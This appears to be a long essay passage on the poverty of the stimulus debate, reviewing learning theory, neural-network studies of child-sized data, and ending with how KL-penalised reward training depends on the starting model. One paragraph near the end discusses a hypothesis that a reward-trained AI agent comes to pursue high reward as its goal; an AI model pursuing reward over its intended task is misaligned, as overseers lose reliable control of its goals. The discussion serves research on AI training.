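All these learners have some preference among the hypotheses that fit. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert made famous in the 1990s, show that a learner without one has no basis for predicting unseen cases. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a simple version by counting. Suppose there are *n* possible inputs, each with one of *k* outputs, and the learner has seen the right output for *m* of them. Then kⁿ⁻ᵐ rules fit what it has seen. For any unseen input, each of the *k* outputs is correct under exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these rules. In the 256-rule example, which has eight inputs, two outputs and five observations, eight rules survive, and they split four to four on each unseen input.

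Whatever method the learner uses, its prediction for an unseen input is therefore correct under exactly one in *k* of the surviving rules. Averaged over all possible rules, no learner does better than chance, and a learner that beats chance under some rules must do worse than chance under others.

The theorem depends on that average, which gives every possible rule the same weight, and nearly all of those rules have no pattern. If our world's rule were chosen at random from among them, nobody could learn anything. The theorem shows that a learner succeeds only if its bias suits its world. It does not show that learning fails in our world, because no one has a good reason to think that our world's rule was chosen that way.

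Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the same counting argument applies to learning a bias from experience. If every sequence of problems is equally likely, the problems solved so far give no information about the next one. They illustrate this with a hypothetical case of evolution, in which each creature has a fixed rule for responding to inputs and dies if it responds wrongly. If the first generation contains every possible rule in equal numbers, the creatures that survive three days of tests do no better than chance on the fourth. Selection helps only if some rules were initially more common than others, as they would be if simple chemical machinery produced them. This supports the weak claim, which Quine and Tomasello both accept, that learners start with some bias. A preference for short programs, which is not specific to language, would be enough.

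### Simple in which language?

Suppose a learner sees that a rule on the numbers 0 to 18 turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that the rule leaves every number alone, so that 0 stays 0. Ebtekar and colleagues give another rule, x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), in arithmetic that returns to 0 after 18. It fits all three observations but turns 0 into 9. The first rule looks simpler, but that depends on the notation, as with "grue".

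Any preference among hypotheses can be described as a preference for simplicity. We can assign a one-bit code to a hypothesis with a probability of one half, and a ten-bit code to one with a probability of 1/1,024. The hypotheses the learner considers most probable then have the shortest descriptions, whatever they are. So the advice to choose the simplest grammar has no content until someone chooses the language in which to describe grammars.

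Chater and Vitányi have a partial answer. They use general-purpose programming languages, each of which can imitate any other through a translating program. Switching languages therefore changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits, however much data there is. This difference ceases to matter with endless data, but it may matter a great deal with a child's data. A translating program of 1,000 bits could change the starting odds by a factor of about 10³⁰¹. In the tenfold example, the learner would need 301 sentences to make up for that. If the missing type would account for 1 sentence in 10,000, the learner would need nearly 7 million.

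Nativists can describe an innate grammar as a language for describing grammars, in which human grammars have short descriptions and other grammars have long ones. Chater and Vitányi acknowledge that the amount of data a learner needs depends on how it represents that data. So their disagreement with nativists is largely about which representation children start with.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose that a hypothesis counts as simple for a learner if a short program can produce it from the information the learner already has. They prove that, beyond a fixed amount, a rival can predict better than their ideal learner only to the extent that the rival's code contains extra information about the data. For a child, this would mean that an innate grammar helps to the extent that it already contains information about the language the child will encounter. The theorem does not determine how much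 information that is. Ebtekar and colleagues also note that several philosophers reject this approach as a standard for good reasoning.

### Correct sentences without knowing the language

In ordinary life, learners must also say new things that are correct. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, keep Gold's opponent but do not ask the learner to identify the language. Instead, after each example, the learner must produce a sentence that the opponent has not yet shown. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its sentences belong to the target language, although nobody tells it whether they do. *Generation from Noisy Examples* (2025) describes Gold's and Angluin's work as ruling out identification for the vast majority of language families. By contrast, Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for every collection of infinite languages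 that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

One of their examples uses whole numbers in place of sentences. Each language consists of evenly spaced numbers that continue without end, either upwards from some starting point or in both directions. Suppose the opponent shows 5 and 8. The spacing might be 3 or 1, and the language might or might not continue below 5. But 11, 14 and 17 belong to it in every case, so the learner can keep adding 3 forever without making a mistake. By an argument like Gold's, no learner can identify every language in this class.

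In harder cases, no new sentence belongs to every language that fits, and the learner needs a more careful method:

1. At step *t*, take the first *t* languages on the list and cross out any that lacks a sentence the opponent has shown.
2. Call a remaining language critical if it lies wholly inside every remaining language that comes before it.
3. Produce a new sentence from the last critical language.

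This works because the learner eventually crosses out every language listed before the target that does not contain all of it. Each such language lacks some sentence of the target, and the opponent must eventually show that sentence. Once the last of these languages is crossed out, the target is critical and stays so. Every critical language further down the list lies inside the target, so the last one is either the target or a part of it, and all its sentences are correct. The learner never finds out which language is the target. It still relies on the large prior assumption that the target is somewhere on the list.

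Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that a learner that stays safe in this way may keep switching to smaller languages and so produce only a narrow part of the target. In the number example, it might never produce 6, even if 6 belongs to the target.

Later work studies how much of the target a learner can cover. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) reports that Kleinberg and Fan Wei first proved a learner can cover at least an eighth of the target, measured by counting through its sentences in a fixed order. They later raised this to a half, the best possible guarantee in general, because an opponent who shows one sentence for each one the learner produces can show about half of the target's sentences first. Such an average can hide large gaps. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) requires good coverage in every sufficiently large region,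 where a region might represent a topic or a style. For some lists of languages, no learner can then guarantee any positive share. When sentences vary along two or more dimensions, covering one possible target as well as possible may mean covering another less well.

Allowing mistakes does not always help. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) describes a collection of languages for which no amount of permitted error lets the learner cover more than a vanishing share. The original method also requires the learner to remember every sentence it has seen. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) notes that neither people nor current AI systems do this, and examines how much a learner can forget and still succeed.

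An observer who hears only correct new sentences therefore cannot infer that the speaker has identified the language. This is true even if the sentences cover much of the language, because half coverage is guaranteed even for lists on which identification is impossible. The theorems do not show that any actual speaker has failed to identify the language, since a speaker who had identified it could produce the same sentences. People may not meet Gold's standard either. Chater and Vitányi expect any two native speakers to disagree about infinitely many sentences, most of them far too long or strange for anyone to say.

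Asking a learner to judge sentences can reveal more than listening to what it produces, as in fieldwork. The learner that adds 3 forever makes no mistakes, but it has no basis for answering whether 6 belongs to the language. Even a speaker who judged every sentence correctly would have identified only a set of sentences, and different grammars can generate the same set.

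## What do neural networks trained on child-sized data show?

Researchers can choose every sentence a neural network receives and then test what it has learned, which they cannot do with a child. This lets them study what a learner without innate grammar can do with the speech children hear.

### Taking away the evidence

*What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition* (Warstadt and Bowman, 2022) recommends ablation studies, in which a researcher removes something to see whether the result depends on it. Suppose someone claims that children must hear sentences with several nested clauses, such as "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives", to learn that "live" would be wrong there. A researcher can delete all such sentences from a training text, train a network on the rest and check whether it still prefers "lives". To test whether an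 innate bias is necessary, the researcher trains a network that lacks it.

If the network succeeds, at least one learner can do without the missing help. Several further conditions must hold before the result counts against a nativist claim about children:

- The network had no more data than a child, and no better data. Warstadt and Bowman put a ten-year-old's experience at about 100 million words and that of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, at 200 billion.
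- The researcher removed every sentence of the kind in question.
- The network has no bias of its own that does the same work as the supposed innate one.
- The test requires the knowledge that children have, so that a network cannot pass it with a shortcut.

Networks also lack things that children have, such as sight, tone of voice and people to talk to. If a network succeeds without them, the case against nativist claims is stronger, provided that these things only ever help a learner, but if it fails, their absence may be the reason. Warstadt and Bowman consider successes more informative than failures because it is easier to remove a network's unfair advantages than to give it everything a child has. The method is therefore better suited to refuting nativist claims than to supporting them.

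Even if a network succeeded while meeting every condition, the result would show only that children do not need the innate bias. They might still have it, because a child born with useful knowledge starts ahead of one who must learn it.

### Four tests of grammar

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, applied this method to four parts of English grammar that nativists often cite. Their test, PoSH-Bench, contains 4,500 pairs of sentences like these:

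| Part of grammar | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | Will the man who did read the book leave? | Did the man who read the book will leave? |
| Islands | What did Ruth who helped the girl like? | What did Ruth who helped like the girl? |
| Binding | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

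The unacceptable question follows the first-auxiliary rule. Islands are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot move out of, such as "his car and his bike" in the earlier example about Selim. Binding rules determine whom a word like "himself" can refer to. Here it must refer to someone in its own clause. In the last pair, "Who do you want to laugh?" is fine, but English speakers do not shorten "want to" when the question asks who will do the laughing.

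Yang and colleagues assembled training texts of 10, 30 and 50 million words, a range based on estimates of how many words children hear by age five. About three-quarters of the words came from transcribed speech and film subtitles, and the rest from simple stories, books and encyclopedia articles. The researchers then deleted the sentences that directly support the correct rules over rival ones. They trained small versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Like most current language models, it is a type of network called a transformer. For comparison, they trained a much cruder model that predicts each word from only the four words before it.

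A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence than to the unacceptable one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The transformer scores below are averages over three training runs. The 100-million-word text still included the decisive sentences.

| | Transformer, 10 million words | Transformer, 50 million | Transformer, 100 million | Four-word model, 50 million | Older children |
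|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 56% | 54% | 52% | 57% | 80% |
| Islands | 68% | 72% | 82% | 61% | 78% and 93% |
| Binding | 53% | 65% | 73% | 43% | 89% |
| "Wanna" | 78% | 85% | 92% | 75% | no figure |

The children's scores come from earlier experiments in which four- to six-year-olds spoke or acted out sentences instead of choosing between two sentences, so the scores are only a rough guide. The two island figures are for different types of island.

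With 10 million words and no direct evidence, the transformer scored above chance on all four tests. Yang and colleagues conclude that innate syntax is not the only possible route to these generalisations, but that children learn more efficiently. The four-word model's results make the first conclusion look less secure. That model cannot represent long clauses, yet it did slightly better than the transformer on questions and nearly as well on "wanna" with 10 million words. A score slightly above chance on those tests therefore does not show that a network has learned a rule about phrases. The results for islands and binding are better evidence, because the transformer scored much higher than the four-word model on those tests.

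The scores for questions should worry an empiricist most. They did not improve with more data, and at 100 million words the transformer scored close to chance when choosing between the correct question and the first-auxiliary error. The children in Crain and Nakayama's first experiment never made that error. Models can nevertheless learn the rule from very large amounts of text. The original GPT-2, which has the same design but was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 79 per cent on questions, and the much larger GPT-5.4 scored over 90 per cent on every part of PoSH-Bench.

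Yang and colleagues also put the decisive sentences back at their natural rate, which for questions is about 0.2 per cent of all sentences. This made no consistent difference, and the transformer scored lower on "wanna" with them. Since the transformer gained nothing from the decisive questions, the dispute about whether children hear enough of them would hardly matter for this network. The kind of text had mixed effects. Transformers trained on Wikipedia scored about 60 per cent on questions, slightly more than those trained on the child-like texts, but did much worse on "wanna", which Wikipedia hardly ever uses.

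### Giving the network some help

If children learn faster, perhaps they have a bias that the transformer lacks. Yang and colleagues tried three candidates with the 10-million-word text.

One method briefly trained the network on an artificial language of matching brackets before any English, to encourage it to link items that belong together at a distance. Another guided the network during training towards words that are close together in a sentence's grammatical structure. The third limited the network at first to nearby words and then gradually let it use more distant ones. This follows the psychologist Elissa Newport's proposal that children's poor memory helps them learn language by making them start with small pieces.

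The second bias produced the largest gains on three broad tests of English grammar, followed by the memory limit. On PoSH-Bench the gains were smaller and less consistent. Grammatical guidance helped with questions and binding but not islands, while combining brackets with limited memory helped with islands. No single bias brought the models to children's level, though Yang and colleagues tried only one version of each and acknowledge that others might work better.

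Guidance from grammatical structure is also limited as a model of how children learn, because it relied on a program that had already analysed each training sentence. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) points out that children hear sentences without such analyses and have to work them out. The result shows that knowing the structure helps, but does not explain how a child could come to know it.

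### Questions with two gaps

In "I know who you talked with yesterday", "with" has no object after it, because "who" supplies the missing person. Linguists call the empty place a gap. In a 2024 study, Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy found that several networks expect a gap after "who", but not inside an island. They concluded that a learner without innate grammar could learn how question words move.

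Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, accepted that networks handle simple cases and tested two exceptions to the island constraints. The first is across-the-board movement, in which a question word leaves a gap in both halves of a structure joined by "and". English speakers can say "What will Selim sell and Mary buy?" but not "What will Selim sell and his bike?" The second is the parasitic gap, a gap inside an island that is acceptable because there is another gap outside it. An example is "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon", which means that John's talking to someone will soon annoy that same person.

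Lan and colleagues used neural networks as stand-ins for a better general learner, without assuming that networks learn like children. If a network came close to the right pattern after a realistic amount of text, such a learner could presumably acquire it too. Their first criterion was lenient. After "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy", a network only had to give "soon" a higher probability than "you", which fills the second gap, after "annoy", and makes the sentence unacceptable. They tested seven networks on thousands of variations of this sentence. The smallest training text consisted of conversations with children and corresponded to about ten months of a child's experience.

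GPT-3, trained on the equivalent of 10,300 years of speech, was right 41 per cent of the time on parasitic gaps and 72 per cent on across-the-board movement. None of the other six models exceeded 18 per cent on parasitic gaps or 30 per cent on across-the-board movement. In a follow-up study, *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv and colleagues, 2025), seven of eight models preferred the unacceptable sentence in the vast majority of pairs.

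A network might favour "you" simply because it is a common word. To allow for this, Lan and colleagues' second criterion compares sentences containing "who" with versions containing "that", such as "I know that John's talking to Mary is going to annoy you soon". The network passes if it favours "soon" over "you" more strongly after "who" than after "that". Scores were mostly higher on this criterion, but only the two networks trained on the most data did convincingly well.

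Lan and colleagues then tested whether the data or the network was responsible. They added a few hundred artificial examples of the two constructions to Wikipedia, trained a transformer on the result and tested it on more complicated sentences. Its score rose from 57 to 97 per cent for across-the-board movement and from 14 to 66 per cent for parasitic gaps by the second criterion, but only from 14 to 36 per cent and from 1 to 5 per cent by the first. They tentatively infer that ordinary text contains too little evidence, which would support the poverty of the stimulus argument, but the result comes from a single training run. The network could also have passed by the second criterion without learning about gaps, if it had learned only that "soon" is likely and "you" unlikely anywhere after "who". Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion does not rule this out.

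Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Exploring Gaps in the APS*, object to the measurements. In these places, GPT-2's surprisal was on average about 11.5 bits higher for words like "soon" than for words like "you", whether or not the sentence contained "who". Words like "soon" therefore got roughly a 3,000th of the probability, and GPT-2 had to overcome this enormous difference, which has little to do with grammar, to meet the first criterion. In a companion paper, *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance* (2025), the same researchers add that "John's talking to" is ambiguous, because "John's" can also mean "John is".

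They wrote 33 new sets of sentences without this problem. GPT-2's score on parasitic gaps rose from 6 to 52 per cent by the first criterion and from 69 to 88 per cent by the second. When they compared how improbable the same word was for GPT-2 after "who" and after "that", the difference was in the expected direction for every arrangement of gaps. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) also found that language models handle parasitic gaps robustly, but across-the-board movement less consistently.

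This is a good reason to doubt that GPT-2 failed to learn about parasitic gaps. But it does not support the claim about children, because GPT-2 was trained on the equivalent of 730 years of speech. The networks trained on realistic amounts of data have yet to pass a fair version of the test.

### The BabyLM results

Since 2023, researchers have competed each year in the BabyLM Challenge to train the best language model on a limited amount of text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main categories, which allow 10 million and 100 million words, and announces a new one for English, Dutch and Chinese.

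*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the first three years together with related studies. On BLiMP, a test with 67,000 pairs of sentences, the best model scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90 per cent, and their combined judgements score 96 per cent. So a small network can learn a great deal of ordinary grammar from about as many words as a child hears. The networks do worse on the constructions in nativist arguments, which are usually much rarer than those in BLiMP.

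The winning models did not learn under a child's conditions either. The one with the best BLiMP scores was partly trained to fill in missing words using the words on both sides, whereas a child hears a sentence from beginning to end. Only about 19 per cent of its training text was transcribed speech. Networks usually go through their text several times, and for its first two years the competition set no limit on this. The organisers argued that people can also return to what they remember hearing. The limit is now ten passes, so a network can process a billion words under the 100-million-word rule. Bazin and colleagues think children have adult-like syntax by age five, after hearing about 50 million words once.

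Training networks on speech to children has not consistently improved their grammar. GPT-2 networks trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on the grammar benchmark BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites inconsistent benefits in English, French and German. Bazin and colleagues suggest that children either have different biases from networks or notice things about their surroundings that a transcript omits, such as whether the speaker is their parent. Another possible explanation is that the grammar BLiMP tests occurs in almost any English text.

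Bazin and colleagues conclude that BabyLM has not refuted the poverty of the stimulus argument or shown that innate grammar is necessary. That seems right. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers goes further in his talk *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks*, where he says that both the successes and the failures of networks highlight the importance of innate linguistic priors. But a network's failure supports this only if the network was otherwise as good a learner as a child, and Bowers himself stresses that the training conditions of networks and children are poorly matched.

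### Which rule does a network prefer?

*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that when a network is trained on so little data, its inductive bias dominates the result. Nobody designed transformers to prefer human grammar, but they may have useful biases by accident.

Thomas McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen studied such biases in "Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?" (2020). They trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the first-auxiliary rule and the main-clause rule. They then tested which rule each network had learned, using statements for which the two rules produce different questions, like "My walrus that will eat can giggle". Most of the networks processed sentences as plain sequences of words, and none of these reliably learned the main-clause rule, but networks whose connections followed each sentence's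 grammatical structure did. Details such as the type of unit also affected the outcome, so it was hard to predict a network's bias from its general design.

Aditya Yedetore and colleagues later trained networks on transcripts of speech to children and gave them the same kind of test. These networks, too, behaved more as if they followed word order than structure. BabyLM includes a related test, in which a network learns to sort sentences from examples that fit both a surface rule ("Does 'the' come before 'a'?") and a grammatical one ("Does the main verb end in '-ing'?"). According to Bazin and colleagues, most competitors' networks tended to follow the surface rule, though the 2023 winner trained on 100 million words leaned slightly towards the grammatical one.

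Other researchers have found conditions under which an ordinary transformer comes to prefer the main-clause rule:

- Shikhar Murty and colleagues (2023) kept training long after the network had mastered its examples.
- Kabir Ahuja and colleagues (2025) used the same examples as the earlier studies, but made the network predict every word of both the statement and the question, instead of only producing the question.
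- Tian Qin and colleagues (2025) used training sentences with more complicated structure.
- Yedetore and Najoung Kim (2024) also trained the network on what the sentences meant.

Ahuja and colleagues explain their result much as Perfors and colleagues did, arguing that a learner that has to account for whole sentences does better with a grammar that has phrases, and can then use those phrases to form questions. This is plausible, and predicting whole sentences is closer to what a child does than converting statements into questions. However, Yang and colleagues note that most of the successes used artificial sentences. Their own transformers, which also learned to predict every word but were trained on much more natural text, still scored close to chance on questions.

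The same transformer architecture can therefore favour either rule, depending on its task, its data and how long it is trained. A researcher cannot tell whether a network has an equivalent of an innate bias just by looking for grammatical rules in its design.

### Languages that no people speak

In "Mission: Impossible Language Models" (2024), Julie Kallini and colleagues found that GPT-2 networks learned ordinary English more efficiently than altered versions of it. Some versions had shuffled or reversed words. In others, a marker for the verb's ending appeared a fixed number of words after the verb, so a speaker would have to count. The experiment tested a claim by Chomsky and others that language models would learn real languages no more easily than ones no human community could have. These critics had concluded that we can't learn anything about human language from the models.

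Any learner, whatever its bias, will find the next word harder to predict when a text's words are in random order, so that comparison reveals little about bias. The counting rules are more informative because they are perfectly regular, but the differences there were smaller. Learning a language more slowly also doesn't show that a model is unable to learn it.

In 2025 Imry Ziv, Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir repeated the comparison with more languages and more kinds of alteration. In most cases GPT-2 learned the altered language as easily as the original, and it did not systematically separate the real languages from the impossible ones. Bowers and his colleague Jeff Mitchell objected that Kallini and colleagues had found only two impossible languages harder than English. Futrell and Mahowald, who coauthored the original study, reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026)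 that all the altered versions were harder. They add that the study itself attributed this to biases in GPT-2 that suit language, though these may also be useful for other tasks.

Futrell and Mahowald also question whether people pass this test. In a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, adults learned impossible rules of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real ones. A nativist can reply that adults can solve a word-order puzzle without learning it as a language. The experiment partly supports this reply, because activity in Broca's area, a part of the brain involved in language, increased with learning only for the real rules.

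Testing one altered version of English at a time therefore provides quite weak evidence. Ziv and colleagues' wider comparison suggests that GPT-2's preferences only loosely match the range of human languages. If so, GPT-2 is a poor model of a child, which makes it a fairer test of whether a learner needs human-like biases.

### Putting a prior into the weights

Researchers can give a network a bias instead of looking for one it already has. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) started with a Bayesian learner, which has an explicit prior, a set of starting probabilities for the languages it might have to learn. Such learners can generalise from a few examples, but the calculations become impractical with a large amount of natural speech.

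They transferred the prior as follows:

1. Draw an artificial language at random, with languages that are probable under the prior coming up more often.
2. Let the network try to learn it from a small sample.
3. Adjust the network's initial weights so that it would have learned that language better.
4. Repeat with thousands of other languages.

The network keeps a starting point from which languages of that kind are easy to learn, rather than what it learned about any one language. McCoy and Griffiths found that the network could then learn new artificial languages from a few examples about as well as the Bayesian learner. Unlike the Bayesian learner, it could also learn from millions of words of speech to children, and it did slightly better on this than a network of the same design with random initial weights.

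This procedure resembles evolution more than childhood, because the prior is in place before the network is trained on any English. It also shows that a strong bias can be hard to see, because the architecture doesn't change and the weights contain no legible list of rules. Chomsky's critics have sometimes asked where in the brain universal grammar could be, and a nativist could point to this network as an example of how a prior might exist without being stored as explicit rules.

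A prior can help a learner even if it isn't the one linguists expected. In *Injecting structural hints*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) trained transformers on artificial languages before natural ones. Pairs of symbols nested inside one another gave the network a useful bias, as expected if recursion (phrases inside phrases of the same kind) is the key to human language, but pairs that crossed without recursion gave it a more useful bias. The result is limited to transformers, but it shows that a learner can benefit from expecting long-distance connections without expecting nested phrases.

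### Futrell and Mahowald's soft biases

Futrell and Mahowald set off a wider debate with "How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models", an article for *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. They argued that language models should change how linguists think about learning, but do not replace linguistic theories. About 25 commentaries followed, and Futrell and Mahowald's reply is dated April 2026.

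Bazin and colleagues list Futrell and Mahowald's article among works that treat language models as refuting the poverty of the stimulus argument. In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald say that their main point was not to argue against innate biases. They think the biases may differ from those that many linguists have proposed. Chomsky's proposal that languages differ only in a few settings excluded any grammar those settings could not produce. Large networks have mostly soft biases, which make some hypotheses more likely than others but exclude few. One example is information locality, a preference for patterns in which words that help to predict one another are close together. Many real languages have this property, and the preference may be useful for much besides language.

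The linguists Jonathan Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz objected that every learner has hard limits too, since none can learn a rule that no computer could calculate. They also argued that a network's biases are specific to its architecture, and so not general. Futrell and Mahowald reply that every learner's biases would be specific by that standard. They care instead about whether the biases restrict the learner to language, and a transformer can learn many other things. They also say that hard limits explain surprisingly little about how large networks generalise, and that the preferences within those limits explain more.

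They are right about both, but the distinction between soft and hard does not settle the older dispute. A learner that starts with odds of a million to one against a grammar has a soft bias, but with only a few years of speech to learn from, it may behave just like a learner that excludes the grammar. A soft bias can also be innate and specific to language, as Futrell and Mahowald accept. Their claim that language does not require narrow, absolute constraints rests largely on the success of networks trained on far more data than a child receives. They agree with several commentators that researchers need to study learning from human-sized data, and say it would be informative if some structures could not be learned from it.

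In a commentary, McCoy raised another possibility, that language models succeed because they have come to represent the structures that generative linguists describe. Futrell and Mahowald say this would be a striking victory for generative linguistics, since a learner with few biases would have arrived at the same structures on its own. But it would not support nativism, because it would mean that a learner can acquire the structures without being born with them.

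### The same sentences with different knowledge

In 2021 Dupre argued that language models are unlikely to help linguists choose between theories of competence, because training makes them imitate performance. The two can differ systematically. Someone in a hurry may say "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", because "cabinet" is the nearest noun, but will usually correct it when given time. Lan and colleagues point out that a network does not distinguish competence from performance. If it gives "is" the higher probability, it has no separate judgement that could correct the error. So a network that copied people's speech perfectly, mistakes included, might still lack the knowledge that lets people recognise those mistakes.

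Warstadt and Bowman answer that researchers can draw conclusions about competence from performance, in networks as in people. They add that a network's competence need not match ours in every respect to show that something is learnable. Dupre himself allowed that networks might help to explain how people acquire competence. But researchers then need tests that a network can pass only if it has the relevant knowledge. The four-word model scored 75 per cent on "wanna", so choosing the right sentence may not be such a test. Researchers can also look for the structure inside the network, but what they find there is hard to interpret too.

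### When a better model is weaker evidence

Researchers have good reason to give networks human-like biases, since such networks might learn as fast as children, make the same mistakes and help to explain why children do both. But the more of these biases a network has, the less we can learn from its success about whether children could do without them. The conclusions we can draw about a disputed bias therefore depend on whether the network has it.

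| | Learns the grammar from a child's data | Does not learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Network without the bias | Learners do not need that bias | The data may be too poor, or the network may be a poor learner in other ways |
| Network with the bias | The bias may be what helps children | That version of the bias is not enough |

McCoy and Griffiths's network belongs in the bottom row. If it had matched a five-year-old, a nativist could have said that children are born with such a prior, an empiricist could have replied that the prior contains no English, and both would have been correct. Yang and colleagues reduced this problem by training the same network with and without each bias, so any difference in the scores was probably due to the bias.

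Comparing people with networks that lack human-like biases can also provide evidence about what is innate. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024), networks remained able to learn new languages much later in training than people do in life. The study treats this as strong evidence that experience alone does not inevitably make late learning harder, and as weak evidence that something innate does so in people. The evidence for the second conclusion is weak because people and networks differ in many other ways.

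The tension is greater for innateness in general than for linguistic nativism. Suppose a network with a limited memory, and no other special help, learned all four parts of PoSH-Bench as well as children do. The result would count against the claim that children need a bias specific to language, since people also use their memory to follow music and find their way home. It would not show that children start without biases, a view hardly anyone holds, because memory limits are presumably innate. A preference for matching brackets would be harder to classify as specific to language or general, because nested structure occurs in arithmetic and plans as well as sentences.

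## Does rewarding a model's behaviour fix what it learns?

The small networks in those experiments mostly learned by predicting words. Developers of AI assistants add a training stage that uses behavioural feedback to make high-scoring answers more likely. They can give a model far more feedback than parents give a child, and they decide which answers score highly. This might seem to let them control what the model learns.

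The claim that rewarding a model's behaviour fixes what it learns has a strong and a weak form. The strong form says that feedback alone determines what a model learns, whatever the model was like beforehand. The weak form says that enough feedback on varied examples determines it for practical purposes, because any remaining differences will rarely affect the model's behaviour in use.

None of the writers in the debates below defends the strong claim. The closest view is one of several hypotheses in *What goals will AIs have?*, an essay about a future AI agent that developers train largely by rewarding success. On this hypothesis, the agent acquires the goal of scoring highly, because any other goal would sometimes reduce its reward, and the optimiser would then change that goal. The essay also gives objections: such cases may be too rare to matter in a finite amount of training, and the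 reward does not constrain behaviour in situations unlike those in training. Three contributors put the chance that this goal would feature prominently at 50, 20 and 5 per cent.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, hold something close to the weak claim. They argue that training only has to produce systems that behave correctly in the situations they are likely to meet, and that such systems have the right goals in every sense that matters in practice. They also think that neural networks have a strong bias towards generalising as people want, so on their view feedback works partly because of that bias.

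### Where the starting model enters

A model trained only to score highly might end up repeating a few high-scoring answers. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it was before this stage of training.

For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y, π(y) the probability that the trained model gives it, and r(y) its reward. The optimiser tries to maximise

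average reward − β × divergence of π from π₀.

The divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the trained model favours answers that the reference model rarely gives. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the best possible policy, meaning the best set of probabilities for the answers:

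π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to statistical physics and control theory.

A short calculation shows why no policy does better. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Putting this in place of the reward turns the quantity to maximise into

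β log Z − β × divergence of π from π\*.

The first term is the same for every policy. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the maximum is at π = π\*.

Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital answers "Canberra" 80 per cent of the time and "It's Canberra" 20 per cent of the time, and graders give both answers a reward of 1. The formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by Z, so the probabilities stay at 80 and 20 per cent however long training lasts. If the model also sometimes gives a wrong answer, feedback makes that answer rarer, but the ratio between the two correct answers remains 4 to 1.

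| Answer | Reward | Before training | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 1 | 40% | 58.5% | 78.6% |
| "It's Canberra" | 1 | 10% | 14.6% | 19.6% |
| "Sydney" | 0 | 50% | 26.9% | 1.8% |

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes's rule. The reference model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the best policy comes from combining them. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that this holds whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check of correctness.

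The strong claim is therefore false for this kind of training. Two developers who give exactly the same rewards but start from different models should end up with different models. By the same formula, graders could make "It's Canberra" as likely as "Canberra" by giving it an extra reward of β × log 4, or about 0.35 when β is 0.25. Overcoming starting odds of a million to one would take an extra reward of about 3.5. Feedback can thus overcome a strong prior if it rewards the answers differently, but answers that get equal rewards keep the relative odds they started with.

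The strong claim would still fail without the penalty. As Korbak and colleagues note, the best policy would then give only the highest-reward answers, but any split between two equally good answers would be optimal, so the outcome would depend on the optimiser. A simple optimiser might raise each answer's score, which determines its probability, in proportion to the answer's current probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. In the table the average reward before training is 0.5, so this optimiser would raise the score of "Canberra" by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and that of "It's Canberra" by only 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. "Canberra" would become even more common relative to "It's Canberra", although the graders like both equally. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself creates this pressure towards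 a single answer, and that the penalty only opposes it.

The exact ratio of 4 to 1 therefore describes an ideal solution. A real network may be unable to represent that solution, and a real optimiser may stop before reaching it, so the result can also depend on the network and the optimiser, not only on the feedback.

### Comparisons and ungraded prompts

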